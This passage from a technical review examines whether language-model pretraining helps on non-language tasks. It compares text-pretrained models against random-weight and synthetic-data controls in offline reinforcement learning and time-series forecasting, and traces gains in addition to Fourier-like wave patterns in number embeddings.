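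Results on ordinary language benchmarks are similarly uneven. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pools results from existing models, finds that natural language reasoning is best when code makes up 15–25% of the pretraining data. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that, in models with a billion parameters, a larger share of code correlated with lower scores on two tests of everyday physical reasoning and higher scores on social reasoning. These correlations are rough because the analysis covers only three shares of code, from 25% to 45%.

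A difference in answer format can look like a difference in reasoning. Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical...*, pretrained copies of GPT-2 on about 200 million tokens each, from one of ten programming languages or one of three English collections. They gave the models three worked examples of a logic puzzle whose answer is "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". Nine of the ten code models scored 29–35% and the English ones 0–14%, but guessing among the three answers gives 33%. The code models had learned to reply with one of the permitted labels, while the English models tended to produce rambling text. After fine-tuning on the puzzles, which teaches any model the format, the models pretrained on English scored higher than those pretrained on code.

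Uchiyama and colleagues also tested which features of the code mattered. Removing comments from the Python data lowered the score from 34% to 23%. Shuffling variable names or replacing them with random strings lowered it to zero, even though the code remained grammatical. The researchers conclude that models learn from the dependencies between parts of a program. That may be true, but the same caution applies here, because a score of zero on this test means only that a model stopped giving valid labels.

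### What the useful data have in common

In all the data that helped, part of each sequence can be predicted from the rest. In LIME and Set, the rest of the input determines the answer completely. In code, a variable name reappears wherever the program uses it. Scrambled English still has words that belong to the same topic, and randomly drawn real words still have pieces that belong together. Invented words drawn independently have no such predictable parts, and pretraining on them gave no benefit.

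*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tests models pretrained on five kinds of program-generated sequences and then fine-tuned to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Pretraining on intact sequences helped, but when the researchers shuffled the tokens before pretraining, no model did better than one with random weights. The shuffled sequences contained the same tokens and the models trained on them in the same way, so neither extra training nor a better scale of weights can explain the gain on that task.

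Shuffled English and shuffled program output gave opposite results because shuffling destroyed more of the structure in the program output. Madasu and Srivastava moved whole words within a sentence, which keeps most of what makes one word useful for predicting another, whereas shuffling a program's output destroys the rule that made it predictable.

Predictability is not enough by itself, since protein sequences also have regularities and pretraining on them mostly did harm. The operations a model must perform to predict the text also matter. Looking up and copying symbols helps with summaries and database queries, and tracking which argument goes with which function helps with COGS-vf, but neither helps a model turn an active sentence into a passive one. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) attributes the value of code to its many compositional and recursive patterns, but notes that nobody yet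 understands the mechanism well.

Pretraining on English does not seem to be necessary. The German–French model did as well on COGS as the English ones, and pretraining on random words raised DeBERTa's score on string and number tasks by nine points. But pretraining on real text still worked better than pretraining on synthetic tasks on all six of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks. Text may contain more kinds of dependency than any one synthetic task does, including some that matter for code and chemistry. If so, a broad enough mixture of synthetic tasks should match real text. A single simple process, such as the random Markov chains that researchers have tried in offline reinforcement learning, should help only where the task needs little from pretraining.

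## Controlled re-tests in offline reinforcement learning and forecasting

Simulated robot control and electricity demand forecasting have as little to do with prose as addition does. In both fields, researchers reported that models pretrained on text outperformed models trained from random weights. Other researchers then repeated the work with controls that most studies of symbolic tasks lack, such as pretraining on random tokens, giving the baseline extra training, and removing the language model. These tasks are not symbolic, since no rule determines the right answer, but the argument for pretraining is the same.

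### How a Decision Transformer works

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions for itself and learns only from recordings of some earlier controller. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns this into sequence prediction. Each recording, or trajectory, becomes a sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the state (for a robot, its posture and speed), a is the action (the forces at its joints), and R is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. If a three-step recording earns rewards of 2, 0 and 5, its returns-to-go are 7, 5 and 5. Small input layers turn each item into a vector, and the transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it. After training, the user gives the model a high return-to-go and the current state, and it produces the kind of action that went with high returns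 in the recordings.

Most of the tests use D4RL, a collection of recordings of simulated robots that run, hop or walk. Each robot has a "medium" set recorded from a half-trained controller, a "medium-replay" set recorded during that controller's training, and a "medium-expert" set that adds recordings of an expert to the medium set. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

### Starting from Wikipedia

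Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a transformer to predict the next token in about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on robot recordings. The model was the same size as the original Decision Transformer, with three layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. They also tried larger ready-made models. They report scores averaged over nine datasets.

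| Starting weights | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Random (the original Decision Transformer) | 74.7 |
| Wikipedia, same size | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | 80.1 |
| Text half of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images | 76.3 |
| ImageGPT, trained to predict pixels | 3.7 |

The Wikipedia model also finished training in 36 to 48 minutes, compared with roughly three hours for the original. Randomly initialized networks did worse as they grew from 600,000 to 84 million parameters, while pretrained ones did better. Reid and colleagues suggest that language and trajectories share structure because both are naturally sequential, whereas ImageGPT had learned from images flattened into lines of pixels. They predicted that everyone would eventually use a pretrained language model for offline reinforcement learning.

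The comparison had several weaknesses. The study took the baseline's scores from the baseline's original paper and timed that paper's code against its own. The pretrained models also trained on two extra objectives that the baseline lacked, one that pulled the robot inputs towards the word embeddings and one that kept the model predicting text. Each score came from only three seeds (training runs that differ in their random choices). With the attention and feedforward layers frozen, the Wikipedia model's score on one hopping dataset fell from 82.1 to 57.7, so the pretrained layers needed further training to reach the higher score.

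### The Markov-chain control

Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the pretraining data had to be language. They reused the code of Reid and colleagues, added a fourth robot to make 12 datasets, and ran 20 seeds for each. Their replacement for Wikipedia was a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The procedure was as follows:

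1. For each of 100 states, draw 100 random numbers from a uniform distribution. Apply a softmax, which raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, to get the probabilities of moving to each state next.
2. Pick a random starting state and keep drawing the next state from the current state's probabilities. This gives long sequences of arbitrary symbols.
3. Treat each state as a token and train the transformer to predict the next one, for 20,000 updates. Wikipedia pretraining took 80,000.
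4. Fine-tune on the robot recordings for 100,000 updates, and average the last four tests.

These sequences contain very little to learn. If the random numbers lie between 0 and 1, as in a related experiment in the same study, no next state is more than about 2.7 times as likely as any other, and even a perfect predictor would face as much uncertainty as if there were about 96 equally likely next states instead of 100. In another condition, Wang and colleagues drew every token independently with equal probability, which leaves nothing to predict.

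| Start | Pretraining updates | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | 0 | 67.7 | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 80,000 | 69.9 | 100% |
| Independent random tokens | 20,000 | 71.3 | about 160% |
| Markov chain | 1,000 | 70.5 | about 130% |
| Markov chain | 20,000 | 73.6 | about 270% |
| Random weights, 80,000 extra updates on robot data | 0 | 70.7 | about 140% |

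All the alternatives did at least as well as Wikipedia. In the last row, the baseline got as many updates as the Wikipedia model did in total, including pretraining, and the Wikipedia model's lead disappeared. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of states from 10 to 100,000, let the next state depend on two or five earlier ones, and varied how predictable the chain was. All these variants scored between 71.7 and 74.0, and longer dependence did not help.

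The standard deviation between seeds averages about 5 points, and it is 11 to 14 on the hopping robot's medium-replay data. But with 20 seeds on each of 12 datasets, the standard error of each overall average is only about 0.4 points. The Wikipedia model's 2.2-point lead over random weights is therefore probably real, as is the Markov chain's 3.7-point lead over the Wikipedia model.

The gains are concentrated in a few datasets. Nearly half of the total gain from Markov chain pretraining came from two hopping datasets, and almost none came from the four "medium" datasets. Wikipedia pretraining scored below random weights on four of the 12 datasets, and half of its net gain came from a single hopping dataset.

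The gain that Reid and colleagues reported also shrank. They scored each run by its best test during training. By that measure, on the same nine datasets, the re-test found 73.8 for random weights and 74.7 for Wikipedia, a gain of about one point instead of 3.6. The speedup shrank too. The Wikipedia model needed 13,200 fine-tuning updates to reach 90% of the baseline's final score, while the baseline needed 14,100 and the Markov-chain model 9,600. The two studies defined convergence differently, but a method that trains several times faster should reduce updates by more than 6% under either definition.

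#### Smoother optimisation or transferred features

Wang and colleagues doubt that useful features carried over, since the synthetic data had nothing to do with robots. They suspect that pretraining made the later optimisation smoother. Their results for another algorithm, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), support the doubt about features. CQL estimates the future reward from each action, and their version uses a feedforward network with no attention. Pretraining it to predict the next state from random state and action vectors raised its average from 78.0 to 84.9. Pretraining on independent random data raised it to 83.7. With such data, the best a network can do is give nearly the same output for every input, so it can hardly have learned an operation worth reusing. An extra 100,000 updates on robot data did not help CQL, so longer training does not explain this gain.

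The evidence for smoother optimisation is indirect. They compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, and the pretrained models whose weights changed direction most scored best. The change was largest in the model pretrained on Markov chains and smallest in the one pretrained on Wikipedia. This is a correlation across five kinds of pretraining, and it does not measure how smooth the optimisation was. They also did not test random weights rescaled to match the pretrained ones, the control that recovered much of the gain in other studies. A thousand updates on meaningless tokens might mainly adjust the scale of the weights, which would be a simpler explanation.

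Reid and colleagues found a real gain from pretraining on text and offered a plausible explanation involving sequences, but a control that used no text did better. A text-free control could also outperform text pretraining on symbolic tasks such as palindromes or sums.

But the result does not show that better optimisation also explains the gain on palindromes. The robot tasks require little attention to earlier steps, since a controller can do well by looking mainly at the current state. Reid and colleagues found that tripling the context from 20 to 60 steps did not improve scores, with or without pretraining. Recognising a palindrome, however, requires comparing distant letters. Madasu and Srivastava found that pretraining BERT on independently drawn invented words did not help on their string and number tasks, whereas pretraining on independent tokens did help on the robot tasks. So the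 two kinds of task seem to benefit from different effects of pretraining.

### GPT-2 with little robot data

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier work used language models badly. Their system, LaMo, freezes GPT-2 and adds small trainable matrices to its attention layers (LoRA), so that 0.7% of the transformer is trainable. They also replaced the linear input and output layers with deeper ones and kept the model predicting text during fine-tuning. With 0.5% to 10% of the robot recordings, LaMo averaged 57.4 on three robots, compared with 39.4 for the Decision Transformer.

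One of their own controls, which ran the same system with GPT-2's layers frozen at random values, shows that most of that lead does not come from text. The sparse-reward tasks, which reward the agent only for success, are a simulated kitchen and a reaching arm. The dense-reward tasks are the running, hopping and walking robots. The averages cover datasets of all sizes.

| Tasks | Decision Transformer | LaMo, random frozen layers | LaMo, pretrained frozen layers |
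| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse rewards (9 datasets) | 23.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Dense rewards (12 datasets) | 44.0 | 54.0 | 58.8 |

The version with random layers already provides about two thirds of LaMo's improvement over the Decision Transformer. Pretraining adds another five points, more than pretraining on Wikipedia added in the re-test by Wang and colleagues, but the gain is again mostly on one robot. On average, pretrained layers score 11 points higher than random ones on the hopping robot, 3 points higher on the walking robot, and no higher on the running robot.

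Shi and colleagues say that the inductive bias in language models matters most when data is scarce, but their figures for the three robots don't show this for pretraining itself. LaMo with pretrained layers beats LaMo with random layers by 7.7 points with 0.5% of the data, 2.1 with 1%, 5.4 with 10% and 4.3 with all of it. LaMo's overall design does clearly help when data is scarce. On the walking robot with 0.5% of the data, the Decision Transformer scored 16.7, LaMo with random layers 57.0 and LaMo with pretrained layers 66.9.

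The LaMo paper also tests GPT-2-sized models pretrained on shuffled Wikipedia text and, for fewer steps than usual, on intact text. Both roughly matched the Decision Transformer but fell short of LaMo on some tasks, and the paper takes this as a sign that better language ability helps with control. However, the published GPT-2 used in LaMo was trained on far more text than either model, so the comparison mixes the effects of text quality and quantity. Replacing GPT-2 with LLaMA, a stronger language model, brought no substantial improvement. The paper did not test pretraining on Markov chain data, and its randomly initialized layers used GPT-2's default scale.

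Another of their experiments weakens the argument that images are the wrong kind of sequence. On three Atari games, LaMo built on ImageGPT averaged 113.6 and the Decision Transformer averaged 117.7, so pretraining on images didn't help there but did little harm. The score of 3.7 that Reid and colleagues got from ImageGPT on the robot tasks therefore looks more like the result of failed training than of a lack of shared structure.

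### Heads that look at the current input

If GPT-2 does give the robots something that random weights don't, one can look for it inside the network. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed GPT-2's attention heads one at a time after fine-tuning and measured how much the predicted action changed. The most important heads included three of the twelve in the first layer, which they call Markov heads. (The name refers to situations where only the present state matters, and has nothing to do with the random chains used for pretraining.)

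An attention head scores how well token x matches token y by computing x A yᵀ, where A is a matrix determined by the head's weights. In a Markov head, the numbers on A's diagonal are positive and on average more than eight times as large as the others. The score then roughly measures the similarity between x and y, and since x is usually most similar to itself, each token attends mostly to itself. When the model chooses an action, the head therefore attends mostly to the current state. The proof assumes random input vectors, which is why the pattern carries over to robot data that doesn't resemble text. The three Markov heads remained after fine-tuning.

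This preference helps when the current state is enough to choose an action and hurts when it isn't. Zhao and colleagues tested both cases. Their maze tasks require memory because the agent sees only its own position and the goal, so it must infer the walls from where it has been.

| Task | Random start | GPT-2 start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopping robot, medium data (score, higher is better) | 67.4 | 77.9 |
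| Walking robot, medium data (score, higher is better) | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| Medium maze (steps to the goal, lower is better) | 158.7 | 188.0 |
| Large maze (steps to the goal, lower is better) | 195.3 | 257.3 |

Letting the network learn a weight for each head cut the number of steps in the large maze to 203, and the weight on the Markov heads fell as the model's history got longer. But penalizing those heads lowered the hopping robot's score from 77.4 to 70.8, most of the way back to the Decision Transformer's. The DecisionLLM study found a gain in its maze, but it did not tune the randomly initialized model separately.

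The Markov heads are the best evidence in this field that something specific transfers from a language model. But what transfers is a habit of attending to the current token, which is much simpler than comparing or copying and would not help with a palindrome. Training on text does not reliably produce these heads. GPT-J, a larger model trained on text in the same way as GPT-2, has none and gave little gain on the robot tasks. Text isn't necessary for good results on those tasks either. The Decision Convformer, which replaces attention with filters over the most recent inputs, beat the GPT-2 start on six of nine robot datasets without any pretraining, though it did even worse in the larger mazes.

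### Removing the language model from forecasters

Time-series forecasting means predicting the next values of a series, such as hourly electricity use, from its past values. Several popular methods cut the series into short segments, turn each into a vector and pass the vectors through a language model. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods on 13 datasets. OneFitsAll freezes GPT-2 much as Lu and colleagues did. Time-LLM freezes LLaMA and first maps the series onto its word embeddings. CALF adapts GPT-2 with LoRA.

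"Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?" re-tested three forecasting methods built on language models. It removed the language model from each and either passed the time-series segments straight to the output layer or put a single randomly initialized attention layer or transformer block in its place, then trained the resulting model. With two error measures per dataset, there were 26 comparisons for each method. At least one simplified version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

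Those counts overstate the case against the language models a little, because each one competed against three alternatives at once. If all four versions differed only by chance, one of the three alternatives would win about 19 or 20 times out of 26. So OneFitsAll did no worse than its stripped versions, CALF perhaps slightly worse, and Time-LLM clearly worse. These are still poor results for methods that are so much larger and slower to train. On a weather dataset, Time-LLM had 6.6 billion parameters and trained for 50 hours, while the stripped versions had about 200,000 to 300,000 parameters and trained for about two minutes.

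In another test, Tan and colleagues kept CALF's network and changed only its starting weights. This comparison is the closest to those on symbolic tasks. They counted how often each of four versions had the lowest error across eight datasets and two error measures.

| Version of CALF | Times best, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Pretrained, then adapted to the series | 3 |
| Random weights, trained on the series | 8 |
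| Pretrained and frozen | 5 |
| Random and frozen | 0 |

The differences are tiny, often in the third decimal place, so the counts are not a reliable ranking. But pretrained weights consistently beat random ones when the language model was frozen, in 14 of the 16 cases, and the advantage disappeared when the weights could train. Rothermel and colleagues found the same pattern on ListOps.

The language models did not help even when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM and its version without a language model won about equally often, and CALF did worse than its versions without one in 12 of 14 cases. Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input series, reasoning that this should hurt a model more if it had learned about order from text. On electricity transformer data, shuffling did not hurt the language models more. On a small influenza dataset, however, it raised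 Time-LLM's error by 99% and that of its versions without a language model by 73% to 77%, so the results are less uniform than their conclusion suggests.

### The reply at larger scale

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence on language models in forecasting mixed and adds that a fair test must keep everything around the language model fixed, including the input layers, preprocessing and tuning budget. The main evidence on the other side comes from Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* that earlier tests were too small. They trained on 55 datasets together and kept seven more for testing on unfamiliar data, with over eight billion observations in all. Each network used a complete GPT-2 with pretrained weights, the same GPT-2 with random weights, or no language model.

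In one design, GPT-2 stays frozen and the series is mapped onto its word embeddings. Pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17 test datasets, but the frozen random network is a very weak baseline, since it also did worse than using no language model on every dataset. The pretrained network beat the version with no language model on 12 of 17, including six of the seven unfamiliar datasets. In the other design, all the weights are trained, and pretrained weights beat random ones on 12 of 17, including five of the seven unfamiliar datasets. If both options were equally likely to win on each dataset, the pretrained one would win at least 12 of 17 about 7% of the time. The results lean towards pretraining, more so on unfamiliar data with the frozen design, but they are not conclusive.

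The networks of Qiu and colleagues receive an English prompt alongside the numbers. It names the dataset, gives background and lists statistics of the recent values, and more informative prompts lowered the errors. A pretrained GPT-2 can use some of the information in such a prompt from the start, while a randomly initialized one has to learn what the words mean from the forecasting data. Part of the gain from pretraining may therefore come from understanding text about the series, which would not help a model that receives only digits or brackets.

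## What is carried over: number embeddings and addition

Addition is the task where researchers have come closest to finding out what pretraining leaves in the weights. Much of the benefit there comes from the number embeddings the model learned from text.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL (48 layers, about 1.5 billion parameters) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". The two numbers went up to 260, and the questions came in five English wordings. After training on 80% of the pairs, the pretrained model got 99.74% of held-out sums right. The same network trained from random weights got 94.44% right, making about twenty times as many mistakes, and many of its answers were off by exactly one.

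### Numbers as positions on waves

A number's last digit can be represented by the hand of a dial with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9. The hand moves one mark each time the number goes up by one, so it points to 5 for 15 and to 3 for 93. Turning the hand three marks on from 5 gives 8, the last digit of 15 + 93. This method finds the last digit of a sum for numbers of any size, without carrying.

A model can store the hand's position for a number x as two values, cos(2πx/10) and sin(2πx/10). As x grows, each value follows a wave with a period of 10, meaning that it repeats every ten numbers. A wave with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with a period of 5 gives the remainder after division by 5. Waves with periods in the hundreds change so slowly that they give only a number's rough size. A model has Fourier features if a few such waves make up much of its representation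 of numbers.

GPT-2-XL has a single token for every number up to 520. Zhou and colleagues lined up the embeddings in numerical order and used the Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves, to measure the strength of each wave. Short waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. (A wave with period 2.5 repeats twice every five numbers, so it also depends only on the remainder after division by 5.) Other pretrained models had similar patterns, but no short wave stood out in the network trained from scratch on addition.

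### How the waves add 15 and 93

A language model gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. The same waves appear in GPT-2-XL's scores, where each should peak at the right answer. Since 15 and 93 are both odd, their sum is even. They leave remainders of 0 and 3 after division by 5, so the sum leaves 3. Their last digits add up to 8. Suppose, for simplicity, that the four short waves all have height 1 and all peak at 108:

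| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 2.5 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 106 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 107 | −1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.69 |
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 109 | −1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.69 |
| 113 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short waves give 107 and 109 much lower scores than 108, but they score 98, 108 and 118 the same. The slow waves separate these three because they give higher scores to numbers around 108. Their peaks don't have to be exactly at 108, since a slow wave that peaks at 112 still scores 108 higher than 118. In GPT-2-XL, the five strongest waves in the final scores are enough to pick out 108.

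The network trained from scratch has only the slow waves. A wave with a period of 520 is almost flat near its peak, so a small error in placing the peak makes the network answer 107 or 109 instead of 108. This would explain why so many of its mistakes are off by one.

### Removing the waves

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2-XL relies on the waves. They removed either the slow waves or the fast ones (those with a period of about 10 or shorter) from the output of the attention layers, the feedforward layers or both. Accuracy was 99.7% with nothing removed.

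| Waves removed | From attention layers | From feedforward layers | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The feedforward layers mostly supply the rough size of the answer, and the attention layers mostly supply the remainders. Removing the slow waves from the feedforward layers caused errors of 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers caused errors of less than 6. Removing the fast waves from the feedforward layers as well lowered accuracy by another 51 points, so those layers must supply some of the remainders too.

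GPT-2-XL had been fine-tuned on addition, but models without such training also use waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three released models with six to eight billion parameters. They found that waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line for size, describe the models' vectors for numbers well, and they call this shape a helix. To check that the models use it, they gave a model a sum such as 20 + 30 and replaced its internal vector for 20 with the one the helix formula predicts for 25. The score for the new answer (here 55) rose by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's real vector for 25. A formula using powers of the number instead of waves raised the score by only 3.1.

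In GPT-J, one of the three, a few attention heads copy both helices to the last position, and feedforward layers then combine them into the helix of the sum. Attention plays a smaller role here than in GPT-2-XL, so both studies found the waves, but they differ on which layers do the adding. Having the helix doesn't guarantee good arithmetic, since GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100 right.

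### The embedding transplant

These results show that pretrained models use the waves, but not that the waves are what pretraining contributes. To test that, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-2-small, the 12-layer version. Trained from scratch on the same sums, it reached 53.95% accuracy. They then gave it the pretrained model's token embeddings, froze them, and started every other layer from random weights. With all five random seeds, it learned much faster and reached 100%.

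The attention and feedforward layers in this experiment had never processed any text, so they could not have stored any operation learned from it. On this task, the benefit of pretraining comes from how the input represents numbers. The frozen-layer tests instead kept the inner layers and trained the embeddings, and Zhong and Andreas's random transformers learned to add this way. Both results suggest that addition is easy once the numbers are in a suitable format. GPT-2 normally uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible answers, so the transplant probably supplied the waves at both the input and the output.

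The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. A score of 53.95% is low for a 12-layer network, since Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer networks from scratch to add ten-digit numbers perfectly, though on many more examples. A better training recipe might have narrowed the 46-point gap considerably. The transplant alone also can't show how much of the gain comes from the waves and how much from the scale of the embeddings. Assigning the same vectors to the wrong numbers would test this, because it would keep the scale but destroy the order.

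The result fits poorly with the argument for reusable operations. Those are supposed to work on any words, whereas the embedding of "93" belongs to one token. It would be useless for palindromes, or for sums written in invented symbols. Decimal numbers are also common in text, so adding them is not entirely unrelated to natural language. These embeddings also cannot explain every gain in arithmetic. Their waves have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit the decimal system, so the pretrained T5's advantage in learning base-19 addition presumably came from something else.

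### Why text produces the waves

The waves appear in most language models that researchers have examined. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, trained small decoders to read a number's exact value from its embedding. Decoders designed to read waves were nearly always right, even for numbers left out of their training. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families and found that the same 63 waves were the strongest in all of them.

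At least one model is an exception. OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has little of the wave pattern, yet Kadlčík and colleagues found that it got only 0.05% of sums wrong. Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters, so they did not test whether this one fits their near-universal pattern. The waves are evidently common but not necessary for accurate addition.

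It is also hard to tell whether cleaner waves make a model more accurate. Kadlčík and colleagues found four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999) whose embeddings in a small Llama model did not fit the wave pattern, and adjusted those embeddings to fit. The error rate on sums involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 42% of division errors by pushing a model's internal vectors towards the wave pattern of the right answer. Because this intervention supplies the answer, it shows that later layers can read the format, but not that better waves would improve the calculation.

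In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why waves form. Suppose that how often two words appear together depends only on how far apart they are in a sequence such as the calendar. This is roughly true of months, since March appears with April about as often as June does with July. They prove that simple word-embedding models trained on such text must learn vectors made of sine waves, which places the months on a circle. The circle remains even if every sentence that mentions two months is deleted, because other seasonal words still tie each month to its time of year.

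This theory doesn't fully explain number embeddings. When the link between two words fades smoothly with distance, as Karkada and colleagues found for months and years, slow waves are stronger than fast ones. This is consistent with the slow waves in number embeddings, but not with the extra strength at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Those periods probably come from the decimal system and people's habit of writing round numbers.

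Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested where the fast waves come from. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. But a strong wave is not always usable. Suppose a model stores each number as its last digit plus 20 times the remaining digits, so that 7, 8, 17 and 18 become 7, 8, 27 and 28. These values have a pattern with period 10, but no single cutoff separates the numbers that end in 7 from those that end in 8. An LSTM trained on the same text as a transformer had stronger waves than the transformer, but a simple classifier couldn't read any remainders from them.

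To find out what makes the waves usable, Fu and colleagues pretrained transformers with about 300 million parameters on roughly ten billion tokens of web text, changing the numbers or limiting what the model could see. They then measured how well a simple classifier could predict a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect accuracy).

| Change during pretraining | Last digit readable |
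| --- | --- |
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Only one neighbouring token visible | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The model learns usable waves from the words and other numbers near each number. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned two of these models on sums with six and nine digits, one pretrained on intact text and the other on text with its numbers randomly replaced. The model pretrained on intact text learned much faster. This is a cleaner test than a comparison with random weights, because both models were pretrained on the same prose and only the numbers differed. The result ties the benefit to the numbers in the text, but not to the embeddings alone, because random replacement also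 destroys any sums and tables in the text, so the later layers may have learned less too.

### Models trained only on addition

Training on addition alone can also produce these waves. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights, only on addition, and the outcome depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into groups of three, the models learned to add almost perfectly and developed clean waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. No regular pattern formed when the numbers had up to three digits and each was a single token. Whether a model could do sums it had not seen varied with the optimiser and the random seed.

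The reason is that sums wrap around when a long number is split into several tokens. To add 750 and 600 inside a longer number, the model writes 350 and carries 1, so it needs the remainder after division by 1,000. Since 1,000 is 2³ × 5³, waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 all help. When a whole number is one token, nothing wraps around, and the model can treat the tokens as arbitrary labels. The useful periods also depend on the number base. Models trained to add in base 15 developed waves with periods of 3, 5 and 15.

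Every number in the GPT-2 experiments was a single token, and training from scratch in that setting does little to produce fast waves. The transplant may therefore have helped so much partly because the model could not learn fast waves from the task itself. On longer sums, where a model can learn them from the task, pretrained embeddings should reduce the number of training examples needed more than they raise final accuracy. The fine-tuning test on six and nine digits is consistent with this, since it found a difference in training speed.

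### Building the waves in by hand

If the benefit lies in the format of the numbers, a researcher could supply that format directly and skip the language pretraining. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does this by turning each whole number into a single token with fixed waves of period 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, one for each digit. The model also produces its answer as waves, which a fixed rule converts back to digits.

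On sums of six-digit decimals, a transformer with about 38 million parameters, trained from scratch with these embeddings, reached 99% accuracy from 6,400 examples, while the same kind of model needed 409,600 with ordinary tokens. With only 3,200 examples, it beat a pretrained Llama model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on the task. On this task, a good hand-made format helped more than language pretraining. The comparison is not entirely equal, because the Llama model kept its usual tokens and had to write its answer in several pieces, while the small model produced it in one step.

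Accuracy depends heavily on the wave's period. It was 100% with a base period of 10, with or without added periods of 2 and 5, but 1.5% with 5 alone, because 2 and 7 then look the same. Other kinds of embedding also help. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) kept ordinary digits but added an embedding of each digit's position within the number, which greatly improved accuracy on sums longer than those in training.

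Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, ran the best-controlled test of whether the geometry itself helps. They pretrained small models on web text in which 2% of the tokens were addition problems. In one of two conditions, they added a training signal that rewarded the model when the similarities between its vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 matched those between points on a helix. The signal raised accuracy on new sums, averaged over training, from 18% to 70% in a model with 53 million parameters and from 24% to 77% in one with 505 million.

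Each version trained at its own best learning rate, so a badly tuned baseline does not explain the gain. Hong and colleagues also tried a shuffled helix, which assigned the same points to the wrong numbers, and it made the models worse. This is close to the control the transplant needed, and it indicates that the order of the numbers matters, not just the strength of the signal. Both versions had trained on English, typically 300 million tokens, so a modest amount of text evidently did not give them good enough embeddings. When OLMo 2 7B was fine-tuned on addition from a point early in its pretraining, it reached 90% accuracy about five times sooner with the helix than without it. The helix harmed models that had already learned to add.

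The helix helps with addition but hurts multiplication. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) explains why mathematically. To add two numbers stored as waves, a model only has to combine each wave with the matching wave in the other number, like turning the hand of a dial. To multiply them, it has to use many waves at once, in a computation equivalent to long multiplication. This makes multiplication harder to learn, but the small transformer with built-in waves still reached 100% on products of three-digit numbers.

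Kreitner and colleagues propose representing numbers with the bits computers use to store decimals, instead of with waves, and report that small language models then learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Pretraining on text gives a model a number format that happens to suit addition, but a researcher who knows the task can often choose a better one.

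## Theory and tests of length: copying and retrieval

In most of the comparisons so far, pretraining let a network learn a task faster or from fewer examples. A stronger claim would be that it lets a transformer learn something its architecture otherwise prevents. Input length is a good way to test this, because transformers often get short inputs right and fail on longer ones, as T5 did with routes longer than those in its training set. Pretraining on billions of words may remove such failures if they come from too little training, but should leave them in place if they come from the architecture. Veitsman and colleagues tested this on two of the simplest tasks for a language model, finding a symbol in a string and copying a string.

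### Induction heads and anti-induction heads

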